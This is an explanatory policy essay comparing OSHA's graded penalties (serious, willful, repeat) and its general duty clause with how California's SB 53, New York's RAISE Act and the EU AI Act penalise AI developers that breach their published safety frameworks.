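# Grading AI developers' breaches of their safety frameworks: the workplace-safety model of serious, willful and repeat violations

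## How workplace violations are graded and what AI developers have promised

Workplace-safety law in the United States uses graded penalties, which are fines that depend on the kind of violation as well as the number of violations. An employer who leaves the edge of a high floor unguarded can expect to pay more if a fall could kill someone, even more if the employer knew the rule and ignored it, and more if an inspector had already caught the company doing the same thing.

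Recent laws in California and New York require large AI developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for, limit and manage catastrophic risks from their models. Each state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks the rules, but both grade breaches far more coarsely than workplace law does. Whether the workplace classes would suit breaches of AI safety frameworks depends partly on how those classes work and partly on what the developers have promised.

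### From inspection to final order

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes workplace-safety standards, inspects workplaces and cites employers for violations. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also created the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC, usually called the Review Commission), which is independent of OSHA, to resolve disputes over those citations. It works much like a court. The President appoints and the Senate confirms its three members for six-year terms, and a staff of administrative law judges works under them, according to OSHRC's *Guide To Review Commission Procedures* (2020).

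A case starts with an inspection, after which the inspector reports to an OSHA area director. If the director concludes that a violation exists, OSHA issues a citation. As OSHA (2024) explains in a booklet for employers, the citation describes the violation, sets a deadline for correcting it and proposes a penalty. If the employer objects to the penalty, the Review Commission decides the amount.

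The employer then has 15 working days to decide how to respond. It can correct the problem and pay the penalty, or it can contest the citation, the penalty, the deadline for correcting the problem, or all three. It can also ask the area director for an informal conference, where the two sides often discuss a settlement, but the conference does not extend the 15 days. If the employer does not contest within that time, the citation becomes a final order, which no court or agency will review.

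A contest sends the case to one of the Review Commission's judges. While the case is pending, the employer need not pay the contested penalty, and if it disputes the violation itself, its legal duty to correct the hazard is also suspended. The judge holds a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and may uphold, change or throw out any contested item. That decision becomes a final order after 30 days unless one of the three members directs the full Commission to review it. The loser can then go to a federal court of appeals. The parties can settle at any stage, and a settlement also produces a final order. A company's later violation can count as a repeat only if the earlier one ended in a final order.

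The Review Commission, at the top of this structure, has not always been able to decide cases. In November 2025 it was one member short of a quorum and at least 30 cases were waiting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025). The judges below it continued to decide cases. Notices that OSHRC (2026) posted in October and November 2026 list several judges' decisions that became final without review, and others that a member had sent to the full Commission.

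A case from Janesville, Wisconsin, shows what a citation looks like in practice. In February 2026 the lid of an industrial kettle at a food plant burst open under pressure and injured two workers, one of whom later died. In March another lid opened in the same way and killed two more. OSHA cited the company for serious, repeat and other-than-serious violations and proposed penalties of $115,850 for the first inspection and $248,250 for the second (*US Labor Department finds Wisconsin food manufacturer repeatedly exposed workers to safety hazards*, 2026). The company had the usual 15 days to comply, confer with OSHA or contest the citations.

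### The classes of violation

The labels in the Janesville case are classes of violation, and each class has a maximum penalty that OSHA can propose. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026), a memorandum from the acting head of OSHA's enforcement directorate, gives the current amounts. These are unchanged from 2025 because the annual increase depends on October's inflation figure, and a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing one. The definitions below follow OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its instructions to inspectors.

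| Class | What puts a violation in the class | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other-than-serious | It bears directly on safety or health but probably would not cause death or serious physical harm | $16,550 |
| Serious | It could probably lead to death or serious physical harm, and the employer knew of it or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence | $16,550 |
| Repeat | It is substantially similar to an earlier violation by the same employer that has become a final order | $165,514 |
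| Willful | The employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to workers' safety | $165,514 (minimum $11,823) |
| Failure to abate | The employer left a cited violation uncorrected after the deadline | $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days |

The rows of the table don't run from least to most severe, because they sort violations by three different things. Whether a violation is serious or other-than-serious depends on how badly it could hurt someone. Whether it is willful depends on the employer's state of mind. The repeat and failure-to-abate categories depend on what the employer did after an earlier citation.

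A violation can fit just one of these categories or several at once. Suppose a crew is working at an unguarded edge 30 feet above the ground. A fall from there could kill, so the violation is serious if the employer knew or should have known about the edge. If the supervisor knows that the rule requires a guardrail, net or harness and sends the crew up without one, the violation may also be willful. If OSHA cited the same company for the same violation at another site two years ago, and that citation is final, the new violation may also be a repeat. In a July 2026 news release, OSHA (2026) accused a Florida roofing contractor of "willfully, repeatedly" ignoring fall-protection standards, with about $349,000 in proposed fines.

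The definitions of serious and willful violations overlap somewhat. A violation is not serious if the employer could not have found the hazard with reasonable diligence. An enforcer therefore considers the employer's knowledge twice, first to decide whether the violation is serious and then, under a much more demanding test, to decide whether it was willful.

The maximum penalty depends more on willfulness and history than on possible harm. Serious and other-than-serious violations have the same maximum, but willfulness or a relevant history raises it tenfold. Possible harm does affect the minimum. Under OSHA's penalty policy, a serious violation costs at least $1,085, while an other-than-serious one may cost nothing. The penalty for failure to abate can be higher still, because 30 days at the daily maximum comes to $496,500.

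A second fatal case from 2026 shows the same pattern in the size of the penalties. In January a release of hydrogen sulfide gas killed two workers at a pulp mill in Baileyville, Maine, and in March the mill had a chemical fire. OSHA issued four willful and eight serious citations and proposed $794,456 in penalties, according to AIHA's *Maine Pulp Mill Fined More Than $700K for Hazardous Chemical Exposures* (2026). That total is exactly four times the willful maximum plus eight times the serious maximum, so OSHA appears to have proposed the maximum for each citation. The four willful citations account for about 83 percent of the total. The Janesville plant, where three people died and OSHA announced no willful citations, faced less than half as much. The comparison is rough because the cases also differ in other ways, including the number of citations. Still, a legislator who copied only OSHA's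 maximums into an AI law would create a scheme in which the maximum penalty did not depend on the size of the threatened harm.

### What a safety framework contains

AI developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, at first voluntarily. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

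Three kinds of commitment are central to these documents. One is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company added new protections. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with 2021 tools. Nine of the twelve frameworks use thresholds of some kind.

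Another is testing, since a threshold is useless if nobody checks whether a model has crossed it. Nine frameworks say when or how often the company will run its evaluations, typically before release, during training and after release. Seven also say that the company will try to draw out everything the model can do, because a cursory test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

The last is the safeguard that a developer applies when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Amazon promised that its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards." These safeguards include measures to prevent misuse by the public and theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release,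 and eight include conditions for halting development.

Under these commitments, the company tests the model, compares the results with the threshold, adds safeguards if the model has crossed it, and only then releases the model. The company could commit a breach at any step, by skipping the test, misreading the result, installing weaker safeguards than it promised or releasing the model too early.

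Beyond these shared elements, the frameworks differ a good deal in both content and firmness. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic risks alone. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks but describes them as measures that it "may utilize." Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the understanding of these risks was still at an early stage. All twelve companies expected to revise their frameworks over time.

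### From promise to legal duty

California was the first state to turn these promises into law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. The legislature then passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. In the bill's opening findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

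The act's central duty applies to large frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the act's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because they must comply with their own frameworks, breaching one violates the act. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, cybersecurity and the risks of using its models internally.

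The act lets each company choose its own approach. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards," according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, and then do what they said.

New York eventually took a similar approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have set that standard itself, so a developer could have violated it regardless of what its own framework allowed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* recounts how Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets slightly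 more requirements for what a framework contains. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but each developer decides where its tiers lie.

The comparison with workplace safety gets difficult here because OSHA usually enforces rules that the government wrote, many of them specific enough to check with a tape measure or an air sample. The limit for methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, is 25 parts per million averaged over an eight-hour shift. An employer whose workers breathe an average of 100 has exceeded it, regardless of what the employer considers safe. By contrast, no official has said how much risk "sufficiently minimized" allows, and the company that wrote the phrase is also the first to interpret it.

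The contrast has limits. OSHA has adopted some standards that private bodies wrote, such as one for vehicle-mounted work platforms. Where no standard covers a hazard, it can fall back on the general duty clause, a broad requirement to keep workplaces free of recognized dangers. But the private standards came from industry-wide bodies, not the company under inspection, and the government chose which ones to adopt. Even within those standards, OSHA treats only provisions with "shall" or similar mandatory language as binding, a test that many sentences in AI frameworks would fail.

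The two systems also differ in who can change the rules. An employer that wants to depart from an OSHA standard must apply for a variance, and inspectors can still cite the violation until OSHA grants it. A California developer can rewrite its own framework without anyone's permission, though the act requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

This would matter less if the field had agreed on what adequate care looks like, because a court could then compare a weak framework with accepted practice. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," but it does not require them to adopt any particular one. The twelve frameworks that METR compared disagree even about which dangers to cover. The perverse result is that two companies could release equally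 dangerous models with identical safeguards, and only the one that had promised more would have broken its framework.

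## What AI safety laws now charge for a breach, and the tiers California dropped

Under California's AI safety act, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act has no counterpart to workplace law's serious, willful and repeat classes. A court sets the amount based on the severity of the violation, but the act does not define severity.

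For part of the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 sorted breaches by what the developer knew and how much danger the breach created, with maximum penalties ranging from $10,000 to $10 million. Legislators removed these tiers about a week before they passed the bill. The tiers resembled OSHA's classes more closely than anything now in force in California or New York, and they improved on OSHA's classes in one respect.

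### Three versions of one penalty clause

When Senator Scott Wiener brought SB 53 to the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, its penalty clause set one maximum for an ordinary violation and another for a "willful or reckless" one, but left both amounts blank. Only the developer's state of mind could change the maximum, so a company that deliberately published a report late would have faced the same limit as one that deliberately released a dangerous model.

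In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these provisions vague, and Wiener agreed to replace them. Under the committee's amendments, the maximum penalty depended on whether the violation was knowing and whether it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

| | No material risk | Material risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknowing** | $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation | $100,000 |
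| **Knowing** | $100,000 | $1 million for a first violation, $10 million for any later one |

California's dropped tiers would have set a maximum penalty of $10,000, multiplied by ten if the violation was knowing and by ten again if it was dangerous. A second violation that was both knowing and dangerous would have raised the maximum another tenfold. Unlike OSHA's maximums, California's would therefore have risen with potential harm. They would also have risen with each added factor, whereas an OSHA violation that is both willful and repeat has the same maximum as one that is only willful.

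The committee's example of a violation in the lowest tier was publishing a required report late. A developer that did this unknowingly and for the first time would have owed nothing if it cured the violation within 30 days of notice from the Attorney General. Publishing the missing report would have counted as a cure even after the statutory deadline. Knowing or dangerous violations would have had no cure period. That distinction makes sense because some harm can't be undone, such as strangers copying a model's weights.

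The tiers also had weaknesses. The $100,000 maximum applied both to knowing violations that endangered nobody and to unknowing violations that endangered many people. A company that knowingly posted a report a week late would have faced the same maximum penalty as one that unknowingly released a model capable of contributing to mass deaths. The bill then covered companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, so this maximum was less than 0.1% of a covered company's annual revenue.

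"Unknowing" also covered a wide range of conduct, from a company whose careful tests missed something to, arguably, one that suspected a problem and chose not to look. The earlier draft would probably have put the second company in its higher class, since recklessness usually means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk. When the committee replaced "willful or reckless" with "knowing," it may have moved that company into the "unknowing" row, where the maximums are lower. The result isn't certain, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Workplace law does more to separate careless employers from blameless ones, through its test of reasonable diligence.

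The test for danger was also coarse. It put a violation that created a material risk of one serious injury in the same right-hand column as one that risked thousands of deaths.

California had dropped the tiers by September. The enacted text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, penalizes a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is the same for each, $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

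When California dropped the tiers, it lowered the maximum fine only for a second knowing and dangerous violation, from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for a first one did not change, and the maximum for every other kind of violation rose. It went up tenfold in the middle tier and a hundredfold for an innocent late filing, and the developer lost its 30 days to correct the mistake. Critics still described the change as a steep cut. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Jason Winshell wrote that legislators had reduced the maximum fine for a mass-casualty event from $10 million to $1 million, or about $20,000 for each of 50 victims. The per-victim figure assumes that a disaster involves only one violation, but the cap applies to each violation rather than to each event.

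A higher maximum does not necessarily lead to a higher penalty. A judge who considers severity should impose a very small penalty for a late report, but the act sets no steps between zero and $1 million, so the judge would have to devise them. In California's act, "severity" could mean any of several things that OSHA considers separately: the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, how far the developer departed from its framework, or how blameworthy it was.

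The final bill did strengthen the underlying duty. The July version required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety protocol. The enacted version adds "comply with" and lists noncompliance as a separate ground for a penalty. Legislators made a company's promises easier to enforce in the same weeks that they dropped the penalty tiers.

State of mind still matters in one part of the act, the ban on false or misleading statements. According to the text in AGORA, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no such exception for breaches of the framework itself. Suppose a company reasonably but wrongly believes it has finished all the tests its framework requires. It would have a defense if the state sued over its statement that the tests were complete, but no equivalent defense for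 the missing tests. It could still argue that an honest mistake makes that violation less severe.

The act's penalty section applies only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in revenue. Developers that train models above the computing threshold but have less revenue must still publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Among large developers, company size has no stated effect on the amount of the penalty.

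### Who asked for the change

The public record explains the lower penalty ceiling better than it explains the loss of the tiers. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut from $10 million to $1 million among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Others were the removal of independent audits and the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee separately noted that the bill no longer had a "multitiered approach" but gave no reason.

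The main business opponents do not seem to have wanted the tiers removed. After the tiers were dropped, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote to the committee. They objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error," asked for penalties that were "fair, targeted, and proportionate," and repeated an earlier request for at least 60 days to cure a violation. The July tiers would have addressed much of this complaint, because they capped the penalty for an innocent paperwork error at $10,000 and gave a first-time violator 30 days to fix it.

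This makes it unlikely that the trade groups asked for the tiers to be removed, though someone may have argued privately for a simpler clause. Or the tiers may have been dropped during bargaining over the maximum penalty, since a single cap was an easy way for a negotiator to rule out penalties above $1 million.

Wiener told the committee on September 11 that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had been involved. He added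 that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet.

None of this identifies who proposed the single cap. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The reporter then requested legislative records, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters that organizations had sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption, according to a later San Francisco Public Press article. The Legislature does not publish online records of who changes a bill.

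The change also got little public discussion. At the September hearing, Wiener covered it in one sentence: "We establish a penalty of $1 million per violation." Members asked him about innovation, malicious users and companies outside California, but not about the tiers. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and both houses passed it within two days.

When Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's previous bill a year earlier, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." The penalty in SB 53 is enforceable, but a developer cannot tell from the text how much it would have to pay for a given breach.

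### The vetoed bill and New York's law

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, based its main penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill, the percentages did not depend on the developer's state of mind.

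SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its percentages implied maximum penalties of at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The maximums rose with training cost, which is a poor measure of danger, although a developer that can afford a very expensive model can usually afford a larger penalty. The committee pointed out that the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient. A penalty based on the cost of training would then fall too, even though the danger remained the same.

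SB 1047 also had remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. The Attorney General could have asked a court for punitive damages and for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Operators of large computing clusters would have faced separate penalties, starting at $50,000 and rising to $100,000 for later violations.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages produce the same amounts for a $100 million model. The resemblance may be deliberate, because New York's bill also used $100 million in computing costs as a threshold for which developers it covered.

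Negotiations with Governor Hochul reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul's first proposal was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then bargained some stronger provisions back in. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI had lobbied her to align the bill with California's, as had Leading the Future, a political action committee which had money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

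The amended clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, covers the same four failures as California's and also ties the amount to "the severity of the violation." The main difference is that New York sets a higher maximum for a subsequent violation, a term that raises its own problems. This may be one of the provisions that New York's legislators won back. If so, they kept the higher maximum for subsequent violations but accepted a 90 percent cut in the amounts.

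New York also lets a developer argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for any harm. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that California's law has no equivalent clause. The clause could affect how a court judges the severity of a breach. If a criminal used a model in a deadly attack on a hospital, for example, the developer might admit that it skipped a required test but argue that the criminal, not the missing test, caused the deaths. That argument would carry less weight if severity meant the danger the breach created rather than the harm that followed.

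A separate part of the act works more like workplace enforcement. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, giving their owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the program's costs. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the department can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $1,000 a day on a developer that operates without a current statement, files false information or fails to pay on time. OSHA can likewise penalize an employer for each day it leaves a hazard uncorrected. But the department's power covers only registration and fees, and the Attorney General has to go to court over a breach of the safety framework itself.

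### Fines that grow with the company

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore rises with company size once turnover passes 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of up to 300 million euros, while California's maximum would still be $1 million per violation.

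The Commission can impose the fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently," and the maximum is the same for both. To set the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

Article 101 also covers different breaches from the state laws. The Commission can fine providers for breaking duties in the act itself, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, or for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model, but a provider's departure from its own framework is not automatically an infringement. The act gave the Commission the power to impose these fines from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

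The table below compares the main provisions. "Possibly" means that the text does not mention the factor, but a court could consider it as part of severity.

| Provision | Maximum | Harm or danger | State of mind | History | Cure period | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for later offenses | Required for the penalty | No | Yes | No | Indirectly, through training cost |
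| SB 53, early July 2025 | Two blank amounts | No | Yes, if willful or reckless | No | No | No |
| SB 53, committee tiers | $10,000 to $10 million | Yes | Yes, if knowing | In the top tier only | 30 days, for a first violation in the lowest tier | Only to decide who is covered |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | Possibly | Possibly, plus a good-faith exception for statements | Possibly | No | Only to decide who is covered |
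| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, $3 million for later violations | Possibly | Possibly, plus a good-faith exception for statements | Yes | No | Only to decide who is covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Through "gravity" | Intent or negligence required for any fine | Not named as a factor | No | Yes |

Only California's dropped tiers would have specified in advance how much both the danger of a violation and the developer's knowledge of it changed the maximum penalty. But the tiers did not vary with company size above the threshold, so a legislator who revived them would still have to decide whether $100,000 is enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. Europe's law accounts well for company size but sets no separate maximum for deliberate violations. A law could combine the two approaches, for instance by setting each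 of California's tiers as a percentage of revenue.

### Whether federal law displaces the state penalties

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he called a patchwork of state AI rules. The order directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that do not comply, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It also directs the administration to work with Congress on a federal framework.

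The order did not cancel either state's penalties, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Displacing one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's law took effect three weeks after the order. In June 2026 New York's code still contained the penalty section, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, while California's SB 53 has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that this limit could help New York's law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. Both laws have severability clauses, so a court could strike down one provision and leave the rest in force.

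Both states already let developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of the state's own, if a state agency has designated the federal standard as at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it has violated state law, and the state can seek a penalty. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a much broader option, under which a company that complied with federal or international frameworks would count as complying with the state's rules. Legislators limited the option to incident reports, so a developer that broke its own safety framework could not use it as a defense.

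## Finding the duty when the standard of care is unsettled

An enforcer must identify a duty before it can grade a breach. In California and New York, the duty to manage a particular danger comes mostly from the developer's own framework. A company that never promised a safeguard does not breach its framework by omitting it, even if the omission is very dangerous.

Workplace law has two ways to regulate conduct that no specific government rule covers. The general duty clause lets OSHA cite an employer for a danger that no standard addresses. The process safety rule for chemical plants requires employers to write and follow their own procedures, but also holds them to accepted engineering practice.

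### The general duty clause and its four elements

The clause is section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It requires employers to keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" if those hazards are killing or badly injuring workers, or probably will. A House committee explained in 1970 that it would protect people whose working conditions were so unusual that nobody had yet written a standard for them. In its manual for inspectors, OSHA lists four things the agency must prove:

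- The employer exposed its own employees to a hazard.
- The employer or its industry recognized the hazard, or any reasonable person would have.
- The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
- A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

The hazard is the dangerous condition, not the missing precaution. In one of OSHA's examples, workers sanding metal throw sparks near magnesium dust. The inspector should cite the sparks near the dust rather than the lack of ventilation, because the employer may remove the danger by any effective method. An accident can be evidence of a hazard, but OSHA doesn't have to wait for one. It only has to show that the danger was reasonably foreseeable.

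When no written rule covers a hazard, an employer still has reason to act if the hazard is recognized. The most direct evidence of recognition is the employer's own knowledge, so inspectors look for memos, safety rules that name the hazard, reports of near misses and repeated complaints from workers. Past attempts to fix the problem also count if the employer let them lapse or they didn't protect people well enough.

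If the employer did not know of the danger, OSHA can try to show that its industry did, using expert testimony, manufacturers' warnings, industry studies or the precautions that other companies take. Knowledge in a different industry is generally not enough. Without evidence that the employer or its industry knew, OSHA can still argue common sense, but only in flagrant cases. Courts have held, for example, that any reasonable person would see the danger in dumping bricks down an open chute into an alley 26 feet below, where people were working without warning.

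Private consensus standards, such as those of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), serve as evidence in this scheme. If an industry helped draft a standard about a hazard, that can show that the industry recognized the hazard. The standard can also help prove that the hazard is serious and that a remedy exists. But a new ANSI standard "does not automatically create a federal obligation," as Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026) notes. One reason is that such standards often prescribe particular methods, while the clause leaves the method to the employer. Enforcing them directly would also let a private committee write federal law without the public process that OSHA's own standards go through.

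The general duty clause's requirement of likely death or serious harm is almost the same as the harm test for a serious violation, so OSHA never issues an other-than-serious citation under the clause. It can issue a willful one, but a breach of the clause cannot support a criminal prosecution, even if a worker dies, because Congress reserved the criminal penalty for employers who willfully violate a specific standard, rule or order.

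The limits of the last element, feasibility, come largely from *National Realty*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A construction foreman had died after riding on a loader's running board, which company policy forbade. The court set aside the citation because the government had not shown what more the company should have done to enforce that policy. Congress had required workplaces to be "free" of recognized hazards, but the court reasoned that Congress must have meant a duty employers could achieve. An employer must therefore eliminate all preventable hazards, and OSHA must identify a practical way to prevent them.

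To support a citation under the current manual, OSHA's proposed remedy must reduce the danger significantly more than what the employer is already doing. OSHA can draw its evidence from measures that other companies use, or from a precaution that the employer wrote into its own rules but never carried out. It does not have to prove that the industry as a whole accepts the remedy, although such proof helps.

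### A show in which the danger was part of the business

The best-known dispute over the clause began on February 24, 2010, at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida. During a performance, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool and killed her. No OSHA standard covered work with killer whales, so the agency cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. OSHA called the violation willful, proposed a $70,000 penalty and recommended physical barriers or other protection between trainers and whales.

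An administrative law judge upheld the violation but reclassified it from willful to serious and cut the penalty to $7,000, because OSHA had not shown that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law or was plainly indifferent to its trainers' safety. The Review Commission declined to hear the case, so SeaWorld took it to the appeals court that had decided *National Realty* and lost by two votes to one.

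SeaWorld argued that its training program already controlled the danger, so no recognized hazard remained. In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez*, Judge Judith Rogers (2014) treated the company's precautions as evidence that it still considered the orca Tilikum dangerous. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. SeaWorld did not let trainers swim with him, and it made guests and other staff stand at least five feet behind the pool walls or three feet from his head. Its incident reports also described whales that attacked without the expected warning signs or ignored emergency signals.

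The court did not hold that taking a precaution always proves a violation. Rogers contrasted the case with one in which OSHA wanted the Postal Service to give letter carriers more reflective clothing. OSHA lost that case because it could not show that the existing clothing had led to accidents or that the new clothing would have prevented any. SeaWorld's own records, however, showed that its precautions kept failing.

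Those records also helped prove that a remedy was feasible. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld kept trainers at a distance from Tilikum and stopped all performances in deep water. OSHA was asking the company to extend and continue measures it had already adopted, and SeaWorld never argued that they would hurt its profits. The trainers' acceptance of the risk did not matter, because Congress had placed the duty on the employer.

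SeaWorld also said it had no fair notice of what the law required. California's workplace-safety agency had investigated an attack at its San Diego park a few years earlier and issued no citation for the whale hazard. The agency found that SeaWorld followed industry standards and was a recognized leader in training whales. But it also warned that nobody could guarantee trainers' safety in the water, and the federal court gave more weight to that warning. A company can therefore follow its industry's best practice and still violate the clause, if its own experience shows that the practice isn't good enough.

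Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, disagreed with Rogers about who should decide such questions. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 case in which the Review Commission threw out a citation against a chemical manufacturer. The Commission reasoned that if OSHA could call an industry's normal activities a recognized hazard, it would win almost by definition. Kavanaugh thought close contact with whales was as normal to SeaWorld's show as tackling is to football. He argued that OSHA can make roofing safer without changing the roof, but that in a live show the product and the way of producing it are the same. SeaWorld's lawyer had similarly argued in his brief that the clause could not force a company "to change the very product it offers the public" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2014).

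The majority read *Pelron* more narrowly. The hazard there was the possibility that a chemical would accumulate, which nobody could rule out, so the only remedy would have been to close the plant. SeaWorld could comply and still keep its whales, trainers and audience. On these facts the majority had the better argument, because the company was already performing the safer show. The majority's reply to the football comparison was weaker. Rogers observed that SeaWorld had not raised the comparison before the Review Commission, which was a reason not to answer it but left open how to tell an essential danger from a removable one. Administrative Law Matters' *Tort Law Meets Administrative Law Meets a Killer Whale* nonetheless called the dissent "entertaining" but "not compelling," since regulators often depart from the ordinary rules about accepting risk.

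### OSHA's proposal to narrow the clause

Eleven years later, in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA said that it "preliminarily concurs with the dissent's concerns," although the dissenting judge had voted against the agency. OSHA also cited later Supreme Court decisions that require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political significance.

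The proposed rule would excuse an employer from removing a hazard if three conditions held: the activity is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, removing the hazard would mean prohibiting or fundamentally altering the activity, and the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the danger without changing the nature of the activity. The last condition preserves part of the duty, so a stunt company could keep the stunt but would still have to use a safety harness.

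OSHA expected the change to affect only about 1,500 employees, in fields such as extreme sports, animal shows and combat training. But its list of fields is open-ended, and Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* suggested the change could have major effects on emergency response. OSHA's current manual is stricter in that field, allowing citations against employers of fire brigades and rescue crews who fail to assess the hazards, supply protective equipment and train their people.

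The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* strongly opposed any limit on the clause. Mondaq's *OSHA’s Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argued that such critics had misunderstood a narrow proposal. The rule's wording partly supports both sides, because OSHA left "integral" and "fundamentally altering" undefined and asked the public whether to define them.

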